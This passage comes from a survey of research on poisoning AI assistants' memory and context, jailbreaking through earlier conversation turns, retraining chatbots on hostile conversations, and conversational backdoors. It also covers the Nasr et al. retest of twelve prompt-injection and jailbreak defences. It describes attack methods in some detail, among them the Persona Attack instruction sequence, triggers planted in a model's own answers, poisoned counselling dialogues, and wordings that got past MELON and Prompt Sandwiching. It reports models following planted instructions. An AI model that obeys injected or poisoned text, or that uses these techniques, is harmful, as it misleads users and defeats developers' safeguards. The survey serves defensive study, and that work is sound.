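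Like GCG, InjecMEM requires access to the model's parameters. A string found on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Searching on two sizes at once raised the success rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%, but a string found on Qwen and Mistral models did not work on Llama.

GhostWriter uses a plausible sentence instead of such a string. Its success also depends on how much weight a system gives its memories. ExpeL, one of the five memory systems Torres and colleagues tested, stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples instead of established facts. It had the lowest activation rates under GhostWriter, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. But when they planted a standard prompt injection with explicit orders, ExpeL followed the orders 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did.

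Models can rely too heavily on memory even when nobody has tampered with it. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions for which their earlier conversations were relevant but misleading. In one example, a history of number puzzles solved by basic arithmetic made Gemini 3 Flash miss a solution that required a factorial. Its average score was 85.2% without memory and 71.2% with the best of the memory systems tested. The questions were designed to be traps, so the drop doesn't measure how useful memory is in general. But it suggests that removing suspicious wording will not be enough, since these memories contained no attack.

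### Poisoning confined to one thread

The other kind of context poisoning that MITRE lists is a message planted in a thread. The message is already in the context window, so only the third stage remains. Its effect normally ends with the thread, but an agent that saves a summary of the poisoned thread may carry the planted claim into later conversations.

An attacker who can read the thread can also make the planted message more convincing. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, studied an attacker who can read but not change an honest conversation, and who later gets one message to the agent through a web page, an email or a tool's output. Suppose the restaurant's owner has asked her agent to order olive oil and the order has failed. The seller, who can read the conversation, sends an email that mentions the failed order and asks the agent to complete it by buying from him. The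 agent can confirm from the thread that the order failed, but the owner never agreed to buy from this seller.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, ContextLure succeeded in 33.8% of cases, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own injections and 32.3% for the best of the four earlier attacks. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 67.4%, but its main results table lists that number as the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed while under attack. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, ContextLure again did only slightly better than the best earlier attack, at 87.3% against 85.8%.

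Knowledge of the conversation accounts for only part of the improvement. In a further test, the full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time. The rate fell to 38.0% without details from the conversation and to 29.5% without the rewriting that made the request sound urgent or important, so the rewriting mattered more than the details. The conversations were artificial and only five messages long, and a longer real one might give an attacker more details to use.

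Han and colleagues ran the full attack against five defences, without adapting it to any of them. A prompt-injection detector reduced the attack's success rate to 6.2%, while repeating the user's instructions reduced it to 21.6% and marking off outside data reduced it to 27.6%. With the detector, the agent completed only 28.2% of the users' own tasks, though this was more than it completed without a defence.

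### Users who poison their own conversations

In the attacks described so far, somebody plants content to mislead an honest user or their agent. In *Persona Attack* (Park, Ju and colleagues, 2026), the user plants the content to jailbreak the model. The user first sends three instructions that mention nothing forbidden. One asks the model to predict how another language model would respond, another sets a fixed format for the answers, and the last asks for complete answers with no words masked. The user then asks the forbidden question in that format.

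Park and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o with 60 harmful requests from AdvBench. In 95.0% of cases the model did not refuse, and in 88.3% it gave a detailed harmful answer. When they put the same instructions and question into a single message, the figures were 75.0% and 63.3%. This comparison is closer than those in most studies of multi-turn attacks, because the attacker's text was the same in both versions. The difference may come from the model's own replies to the first three instructions, as in Crescendo. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers chose the instruction orders they expected to work best.

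In the paper, "memory" mainly means the conversation history, so the findings give little indication of whether the instructions would still work as saved notes in a new conversation.

### Checks before saving

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, has a language model score each candidate note before the assistant saves it. In the middle of its three settings, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: u for how useful the note is, r for how reliable it seems, o for how trustworthy its origin is, and t for its type. Ordinary facts score 0 for type, contact details 0.1, preferences 0.5 and instructions 1. The program then calculates

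usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the note if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6.

An instruction in an email from an untrusted sender, with an origin score of 0.2, has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the program rejects it. But the false email address is a contact detail, so its vulnerability is only 0.08 even from the same sender. If the model scores the address as essential but gives it zero for reliability, its usefulness is 0.6 and the program saves it. A false statement of fact has a vulnerability of zero wherever it comes from. This may help explain why the middle setting still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

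The strictest setting scores each note directly on whether it could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects any that scores badly. A second model then checks the scores and the source for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first model. With three of the four models, this reduced the share of attacks saved to 15% on average. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, applied the checklist poorly and still admitted 77%. The setting caused little disruption to honest users in a simulated working week.

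Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested AM-Sentry only on attackers who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it could write a note to satisfy the checklist.

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen requests to the shared memory and found the usual trade-off between detection and false positives. A screening prompt written for MINJA's substitutions in medical records caught 131 of 135 attacks on one dataset but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the same medical attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate requests. Giving each user a separate memory would address the problem more directly, although an attacker who took over the victim's account could still poison that memory.

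### Source labels

Another approach is to tell the assistant where a text came from and forbid it to save outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two versions. One adds a rule to the system prompt and uses an automated search to refine its wording. The other wraps outside content in tags that mark it as untrusted and adds a reminder not to save it.

These are the memory defences covered here that have been tested against an adaptive attacker. The researchers reran their attack search with access to the defended prompts, so that it could look for wordings that got past them. The table shows how often each model saved a false note about the user's preferences or beliefs under the original attack and under the adaptive one.

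| Model | No defence | Refined rule: original → adaptive | Source tags: original → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |

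The refined rule failed on Kimi most of the time under the adaptive attack, although a static evaluation would have made it look excellent on every model. The tags worked well on four models and poorly on the other two, so a developer would need to test them on the model in use.

Even a success rate of zero does not guarantee that a defence will hold. Against the tags on DeepSeek, the adaptive attack did worse than the original attack, so its search had missed wordings already known to work better. A more persistent attacker might do better in the other tests too.

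The refined rule did not stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to save. But an email assistant also has good reason to save facts from email, such as a colleague's new address or a changed deadline. A ban on saving outside content would block these notes along with the false ones. Dash and colleagues suggest recording each note's origin, so that the assistant can save notes from outside content but trust them less later. They have not tested this.

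### Separating facts from instructions

An assistant can also check notes when it retrieves them. AM-Sentry has an optional screen that treats retrieved notes as data and drops any that contain orders, unless the source is trusted. It also drops notes that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the screen and the strictest saving policy together, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on Llama and less than 12% on three other models. No adaptive attacker has tried to beat either the screen or the saving policy.

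The extra criteria are necessary because many attacks contain no commands. Torres and colleagues wrote each GhostWriter payload in two styles, one that gave commands and one that politely described a false state of affairs. When asked to look for prompt injection, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the commands but only 6% of the descriptions. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tried also caught 84% of the attacks that left clear signs in the text but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content.

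Tian and colleagues also put filters at the retrieval stage. Three detectors rejected less than 1% of harmless memories but only reduced InjecMEM's overall success from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop the attack completely also rejected 71.8% of harmless memories. The attack was not designed to evade any of these filters.

### User review

Many assistants let users see their saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, users can read and delete individual memories or turn memory off. Microsoft advises people to check their saved memories, remove any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link.

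Reviewing saved notes works best for catching short, odd ones, such as a note naming an unfamiliar company as a trusted source. A note that the user prefers a certain olive oil is harder to catch, because it looks like something the user might have said. Users also have to think to check. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes MemGhost, an attack designed to make a personal agent save the planted note without telling the user, and reports that it worked on agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models. An assistant could ask for confirmation before each save, but people who often see such requests may approve them without reading them.

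Some memories are also impractical to review. MemoryOS stores whole exchanges, so a user would have to reread old conversations to find a planted one. In a shared memory like the one MINJA targets, the poisoned records come from someone else's requests, and the victim may have no way to see them.

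## Chatbots that are retrained on their conversations

If a developer trains a model on its conversations with users, hostile messages can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Unlike a saved note, which leaves the weights unchanged, this change can't be removed by deleting a single entry.

### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was meant to learn more about language the more people it talked to. Within a day it was posting offensive tweets, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited an oversight.

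How the attack worked is less certain. PCWorld noted that Lee had not explained it, and that many people believed Tay learned the phrases users told it to repeat. Tay did repeat phrases on command, but whether it learned from them isn't established. If it only repeated them, its users abused a feature rather than poisoning its training.

Later papers tend to skip over this doubt. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) present Tay as a real case of poisoning through retraining, though they acknowledge that the incident provided little technical information. Their own experiment is much better evidence that such an attack can work.

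### A simulated retraining loop

Weeks and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose developer regularly retrains it on recent conversations, a practice called *dialog-based learning*. The loop has three steps:

1. The chatbot talks to its users, and the developer saves the conversations.
2. The developer cuts the conversations into training examples. Each example pairs a user's message, which serves as the correct reply, with the three turns before it.
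3. The developer trains the chatbot on these examples and releases the new version, whose conversations supply the next round of training.

The chatbot is never trained to reproduce its own messages, because that would reinforce its mistakes. This precaution is sensible, but the model learns to imitate its users as a result. An attacker who writes only the user's side of a conversation therefore controls the messages that the model learns to copy from it.

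The researchers attacked two small chatbots. They made one, DD-BART, by training a 140-million-parameter language model on everyday dialogues. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on dialogues chosen for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the honest users, and automated agents played the malicious ones. The most effective agent overall was a chatbot that had been trained on abusive Reddit comments and could produce insults that fitted the conversation. In each poisoned conversation, the malicious agent sent abuse on every one of its turns.

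The table shows how often the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies when this agent had poisoned different shares of the conversations.

| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, harmless messages | DD-BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, harmless messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
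| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

Poisoning 1% of conversations was enough to affect replies, but mainly those to people who were already being abusive. A polite user would have received a toxic reply at most about once in 500 messages, which is still up to 2,000 toxic replies per million harmless messages. In a group chat, a malicious participant could also provoke the chatbot into a toxic reply that everyone else would see. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the classifier that scored the replies missed about a third of toxic comments in its own test.

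The gap between the two kinds of message probably arose because the agents sent abuse at every turn. Most of their insults therefore followed earlier insults, so the chatbot mainly learned to answer abuse with abuse.

Poisoning 1% of the conversations on a busy service would also take a large number of them, such as 100,000 out of ten million. Weeks and colleagues did not model user accounts, so their results don't show how many accounts this would take or whether the developer would notice them. The honest conversations were artificial too, and both chatbots are tiny by current standards.

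### Filters against an attacker who adapts

The obvious defence is to remove toxic messages before training. Weeks and colleagues tried this with their own toxicity classifier and with Perspective API, a widely used moderation service from Google. They tested a version that also screened the chatbot's replies, and a method called ATCON, which keeps the toxic examples but labels them so that the developer can later ask for non-toxic replies.

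They then let the attacker adapt. Before sending each insult, the agent replaced words with synonyms until a publicly available classifier stopped flagging it. The agent had no access to the defender's classifier. The table shows the share of abusive messages that received toxic replies under the original attack and the adaptive one, with 30% of conversations poisoned.

| Defence | DD-BART: original → adaptive | BlenderBot: original → adaptive |
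|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% → 56.8% | 40.1% → 33.8% |
| Training filter, own classifier | 5.9% → 36.7% | 2.2% → 15.8% |
| Training filter, Perspective API | 10.9% → 31.0% | 10.8% → 13.1% |
| Filter on training data and replies | 5.4% → 18.2% | 1.0% → 13.7% |
| ATCON | 6.6% → 33.5% | 2.1% → 16.4% |

Every defence still helped, but much less than it had against the original attack. Even that first test favoured the researchers' own classifier, which had been trained on abuse similar to the attacker's. When they trained a filter on insults alone, the share of toxic examples it caught fell from 97% to 70% for DD-BART and from 96% to 60% for BlenderBot. Perspective API caught only 17.3% of the attack at its recommended setting, so the researchers used a stricter one.

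### Optimus

Several of the same researchers later developed a defence that does not need a filter to catch every offensive example. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harm the missed examples can do. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which 30% of the examples were offensive, after which it gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages. Removing the examples flagged by their best classifier reduced this only to 28.2%, compared with 8.8% for a model trained on clean data.

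Optimus repairs the flagged examples instead of removing them:

1. A safety-trained model reads each example and judges whether it would be safe to continue the conversation. If the answer is no, Optimus treats the example as toxic.
2. Optimus replaces the toxic reply with a harmless one, which can be a stock phrase or a reply that a safety-trained model writes for that conversation.
3. The developer trains the chatbot on the repaired data.
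4. The developer then trains the chatbot to prefer each replacement to the toxic original, using a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO).

Write x for the conversation so far, h for the harmless replacement and t for the toxic reply. The last step maximises the average, over all the flagged examples, of

log σ( β log[π(h | x) / π₀(h | x)] − β log[π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)] ).

π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the chatbot from the end of step 3. The expression increases when the chatbot makes the replacement more likely than the copy did, or the toxic reply less likely. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so pushing a pair further apart gains little once the preference is clear. A lower β lets the chatbot differ more from the copy.

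The toxic examples that the classifier missed remain in the training data. Optimus relies on the chatbot to generalise from the flagged examples to the missed ones, which it mostly did in the main tests. With replacements written for each conversation, toxic replies fell to 1.2% on the offensive data. On a harder set, which included biased opinions and replies that ignored signs of distress, they fell from 59.6% to 3.2%. Both final rates are lower than those for models trained on clean data. The preference training raised total training time from 1.2 to 2.5 hours in one test, not counting the time to write the replacements.

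Optimus's ability to generalise is limited, though. Cheruvu and colleagues weakened the classifier until it caught only 15% of one type of toxic example, and describe Optimus as able to tolerate such extreme bias. When the weakness was in either of the two less common types, the overall rate of toxic replies was 13.6% or lower, close to the 13.1% for clean data, but it was 46% when the weakness was in the most common type, in which the reply agrees with a toxic statement.

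The researchers also reran the 2023 adaptive attack on DD-BART. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 18.1% of abusive messages when the older defence filtered both its training data and its replies, and to 0.6% with Optimus. However, the attacker in that test had adapted to toxicity filters in general, not to Optimus.

In a harder test, the attacker targeted Optimus directly, with full access to the model that writes the replacements. The attacker added suffixes to the poisoned conversations to make that model write toxic replacements, which worked about a tenth of the time. Optimus still held up fairly well. The final chatbot gave toxic replies to 17.3% of toxic messages, compared with 50.1% without a defence.

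All of this depends on the classifier recognising at least some of the poisoned replies as toxic. An attacker could avoid detection by teaching the chatbot something that looks polite, or something it does only in rare circumstances.

### Conversational backdoors

A conversational *backdoor* is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data but shows only when a trigger appears in the dialogue. A developer who tests the model without the trigger is therefore unlikely to notice anything wrong.

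Weeks and colleagues planted a simple backdoor through their retraining loop. The malicious agent sent a harmless message containing an uncommon word, waited for the chatbot's answer and then sent abuse. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART later gave toxic replies to 74.8% of harmless messages containing the word and to 1.3% of those without it. With 1% poisoned, the word triggered toxic replies only 0.1% of the time. On BlenderBot, the backdoor worked well only when the agent's insults were more repetitive, which would make them easier for a developer to spot.

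A trigger can also be spread over several messages. In 2024, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues used common chat expressions such as "thx" and "??" as triggers and placed one in each of the user's turns. In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, they report success rates of at least 96% on four older models with 2% of the training data poisoned.

#### A trigger in the model's own answer

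In these attacks the trigger comes from the user, so a defence can look for it in the user's messages. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in the chatbot's earlier answer instead.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the restaurant's cooking assistant with the trigger word "braise". The curious customer asks for the best way to cook a tough piece of beef, and the assistant recommends that he braise it. He then asks for next month's menu, and the assistant reveals it. Neither of his messages contains the trigger. This jailbreak depends on poisoned training dialogues, so the attacker has to act both before and after training.

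The researchers trained each model on pairs of nearly identical conversations. If the assistant's first answer contained the trigger word, its second answer complied with a harmful request; otherwise, it refused. The contrast teaches the model to comply with harmful requests only when its own earlier answer contains the trigger word. The lowest poisoning rate the researchers report is 5%, but this counts only the harmful conversation in each pair, so an attacker would have to supply about 10% of the training data.

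At that rate, the four models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests once the trigger appeared. After an unrelated first exchange, they still refused 98% to 100% of harmful requests. The models produced the trigger in only 22% to 60% of the test conversations, so the whole attack succeeded much less often. The researchers chose the opening questions partly to study cases where the trigger was missing, and they report that better questions produce it nearly every time.

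They also measured a pattern of internal activity in Llama-2-7B that earlier research had linked to refusing. Replacing one word of the assistant's previous answer with the trigger weakened this activity in 95 of 100 comparisons, even though the user's request was the same.

Four defences made little difference, and the attack still succeeded at least 71% of the time in every test. One removes words that look out of place in the user's message, another translates the message into a second language and back, and a third checks how the model reacts to small changes in the input. The last stores the model's weights at lower precision. None of the four checks whether a request or a reply is harmful. The final request in this attack openly asks for something forbidden, and the reply provides it, so an ordinary safety classifier would have a fair chance of catching either one. The experiments covered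 only conversations in which the request came straight after the trigger, so the effect might fade in longer ones.

#### Poisoned counselling dialogues

Planted behaviour is harder for safety classifiers to detect when it looks like normal advice. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* studies chatbots that guide a user towards a goal, mainly in psychological counselling. In the attack, two people contribute dialogues to a training set, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. The trigger is a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", which an honest client might well use. The attackers want the chatbot to respond to it by steering the client towards medication.

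The researchers tried three versions:

- In the **direct attack**, the chatbot names a particular antidepressant in its next reply.
- In the **three-step attack**, it first comforts the client, then raises the subject of treatment, and finally names a drug.
- In the **open-ended attack**, it keeps steering the client towards professional assessment or treatment over 15 replies, however the client responds.

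With 500 poisoned dialogues, the direct attack succeeded 82% to 92% of the time across two models and two sets of counselling data. With 100, it succeeded at most 19% of the time. The reported poisoning rate of below 0.6% is the number of corrupted replies as a share of all exchanges in the clean data. The 500 poisoned dialogues made up about 10% of the dialogues in one training set and 17% in the other.

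Filtering the training data was almost useless. Two filters based on word rules removed none of the poisoned dialogues, and a safety classifier removed 0.4% to 0.6%. This is understandable, since a counsellor's mention of an antidepressant is not toxic.

The researchers then tested three defences that a developer could apply after training on the poisoned data. One was DPO, the type of preference training that Optimus uses. Another used Llama Guard to screen the chatbot's replies. In the third, a reward model scored the replies for safety, and reinforcement learning trained the chatbot to score higher. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

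| Attack | No defence | DPO | Llama Guard | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.3% | 85.1% | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Three-step | 66.4% | 66.4% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Open-ended | 87.1% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 77.0% |

The direct attack's results with DPO and with no defence differed by one test dialogue out of 134. Llama Guard and reward-model training helped, but the attack still worked at least half the time.

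DPO may have done much better in Optimus than in the counselling study because of the training examples. Optimus builds its pairs from the poisoned conversations themselves, while the counselling study used 10,000 examples from a general safety dataset. Those examples would have provided little training signal to change how the chatbot responded to the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also differ in the behaviour they tried to remove.

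The open-ended figures need a different baseline, because recommending professional help to a desperate client is often good counselling. An unpoisoned model given the same conversation histories recommended it in 59.7% of its replies. The poisoning therefore added about 27 percentage points, and a perfect defence would not bring the figure to zero.

The comparison of defences covers only one model (Llama-3-8B), one dataset and one poisoning level, so it can't show how well these types of defence work in general. The attackers also didn't try to evade the defences.

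Developers could instead check who contributed each dialogue, but the study did not test this. Checking credentials alone would not exclude the attackers, because the study assumes that both meet the requirements for taking part, including any professional qualifications the counsellor needs.

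## Twelve published defences retested by adaptive attackers

Most of the defences described so far faced attackers who knew nothing about them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the results of testing twelve defences with attacks tailored to each one's design. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

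The team tested only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, and the team tested eight of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaking.

### Four kinds of attacker

The team attacked the defences using gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. All four methods involve proposing text, testing it on the defended system, keeping what worked best and revising it.

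The team ran the gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes an attack, reads the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It gets 32 sessions per case, and training then shifts its weights towards attacks that scored well. The researchers also gave the model the part of each paper that explains how the defence works.

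In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, another model rated the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best ones. The search could send up to 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a large budget. They argue that if someone can break a defence by running a cluster of processors for a day, it isn't secure in the way a cipher is. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Against one defence, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score just by repeating the target phrase many times.

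### Prompt-based defences

The simplest defences only add text to the prompt. *Spotlighting* puts markers around part of the text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material. *Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside material, in case the model is no longer following it. In the best cases for the defences, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time or less. The evolutionary search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both defences on three of the four models tested.

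One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as this defence does, doesn't help because the agent carries out the attacker's task in order to fulfil that request.

*RPO* (robust prompt optimisation) uses a gradient search, as GCG does, but to find a string that the developer adds to the prompt to make harmful replies less likely. The search tunes the string on known jailbreaks and on others that automated attacks produce. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

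RPO may have been a weak defence to begin with. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested it against five existing attacks on two older models. They found that it reduced the attacks' success by an average of only 2.2% and lowered the usefulness of the chatbots' ordinary answers by 16.3%.

### Circuit Breakers and other fine-tuning

Of the three defences that retrain the model, only *Circuit Breakers* is aimed at jailbreaks. It trains the model to divert the internal activity that leads to a harmful reply, which should spoil the reply however the attacker words the request. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests. *Revisiting JBShield* notes that Schwinn and Geisler had separately reached the same figure by making three changes to an attack from the original *Circuit Breakers* evaluation. Their attack alters the numbers that represent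 the input inside the model, so it requires access to the model's parameters.

*StruQ* and *MetaSecAlign* train a model to ignore instructions that appear in outside data. In StruQ's test, an attacker tries to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case tried, mostly with texts that imitated a system prompt. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the evolutionary search raised to 96%.

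### Small stand-alone detectors

*Protect AI Detector*, *PromptGuard* and *PIGuard* are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks to screen text for injections. Google's *Model Armor* is a commercial detector whose design isn't public. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the evolutionary search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the others. The search used each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not have.

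Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes about a new procedure, so a detector that blocked them would also block real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some casual attackers. The four detectors are much smaller than the classifier systems that companies such as Anthropic have built around their own chatbots, so the result doesn't transfer directly to those systems.

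### Defences that rely on a secret

The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. *Data Sentinel* gives a separate model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, and the defence flags the text. In the original tests, the defence missed almost no attacks. In the retest, the attacker had to get past this check and make the main model do a different job, such as sorting messages into spam and normal mail instead of judging their tone. The attack got past the check every time, and the main model did the attacker's chosen job with more than 80% accuracy. One successful text redefined the job so that judging tone became a step in detecting spam.

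*MELON* runs the agent twice. Suppose our home cook asks an agent to order flour, and an email it reads contains a hidden instruction to buy the seller's olive oil. MELON repeats the run but replaces the cook's request with a request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent tries to buy the oil in both runs, the email must have prompted the purchase, and MELON flags the attempt.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how MELON worked, because it happened to find texts that took effect only in the real run. When the researchers added that description, the search soon produced instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

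### Fixed and adaptive results on the same model

The original papers used different models and tests, so the fairest comparison is to run both kinds of attack on one model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. The last column shows the median number of queries the search needed when it succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Users' tasks completed | Queries to succeed |
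|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |

Several of these defences added little protection even against the fixed attack. That attack's 1% success rate against Spotlighting came from a run on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted it 95% of the time without the defence. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, so any defence tested on that model with that attack would have looked perfect. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

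PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. The defences also made attackers use more queries, though not many more. Even with PIGuard, a successful search typically needed 46 queries, which a program can easily send.

The defences did somewhat better on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47% and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would overcome this too, but they did not test this.

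### Human attackers

The contest and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could make independent attempts, while the search had one run per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search had its own advantage, because it received feedback from the detectors, while the participants did not know whether a defence was running.

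Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. A company might find that reduction worthwhile, even though at least one attacker eventually succeeded against the defence.

Success rates per submission are hard to interpret, though. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to make an attack easier, so perhaps different people attempted the two versions, or people reused texts that had already worked.

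### Why training on fixed attacks generalises poorly

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all used some automatically generated attacks in training, but they mixed these with simple rules and did not keep searching for new ones as strong as those in the retest. Write ℓ(θ, a) for how badly a model with parameters θ responds to an attack a. Training on a fixed collection of n attacks looks for the parameters that minimise the average,

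(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, aᵢ).

A low average attack success rate on a collection of examples is weak evidence of how a model will handle attacks outside it. The model can achieve that rate by learning what the examples have in common, such as blunt commands or a familiar opening phrase. An attacker can then pursue the same goal with wording that lacks those features.

Nasr and colleagues point to the same problem in image recognition, where researchers spent years training classifiers on altered images. The only version that gave meaningful robustness searched for new attacks during training. It aims to minimise the worst case,

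max over a in A of ℓ(θ, a),

where A is the set of attacks the search can reach. Each time the model improves, the search looks for whatever still works. The protection covers only the attacks in A. For images, A might be every change too small to see, which is easy to define. Nobody has a comparable definition for everything a person might type.

In the DARWIN study, Qi and colleagues tried something close to this with a safety classifier. An attacking program rewrites harmful requests until the classifier misses them, the classifier trains on the results, and the program updates its strategies. The final classifier caught 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks from the same program. On families of attack left out of training, the attack success rate fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. With a fixed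 pool of 50 strategies, it was still 49%.

That is a real improvement against unfamiliar attacks, but one in four still succeeded. The same study shows the limits of training in a loop. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against models from LSA and MAGIC, two earlier projects that had also trained attacker and defender together, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of them. Those models had learned to resist the attackers they trained with, but a new attacker with different strategies could still beat them.

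Training of this kind can also increase false positives, because the classifier may learn to flag any unusual format. Qi and colleagues countered this by disguising harmless requests in the same ways. The classifier let through 80% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 59% without this precaution.

### Training models to reason before they act

A model could also learn a rule and check each case against it. In earlier jailbreak research, reasoning over an explicit safety policy helped models resist unfamiliar attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work with RETA, a defence against prompt injection in which the model reasons over the user's request instead of a safety policy.

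The RETA paper argues that all four types of defence in the twelve-defence study depend on whether text looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker controls that text and can keep rewriting it. RETA instead trains the agent to check, after each thing it reads, whether its next action follows from what the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to order flour has no reason to buy olive oil, however an email words the suggestion.

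The training has two stages. In the first, a simulated attacker looks for injections that work on the original model. It earns a bonus for strategies unlike those it has already found, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one successful trick, which leaves the defender with a large but narrow training set. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the agent for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and explaining how its actions fit the request.

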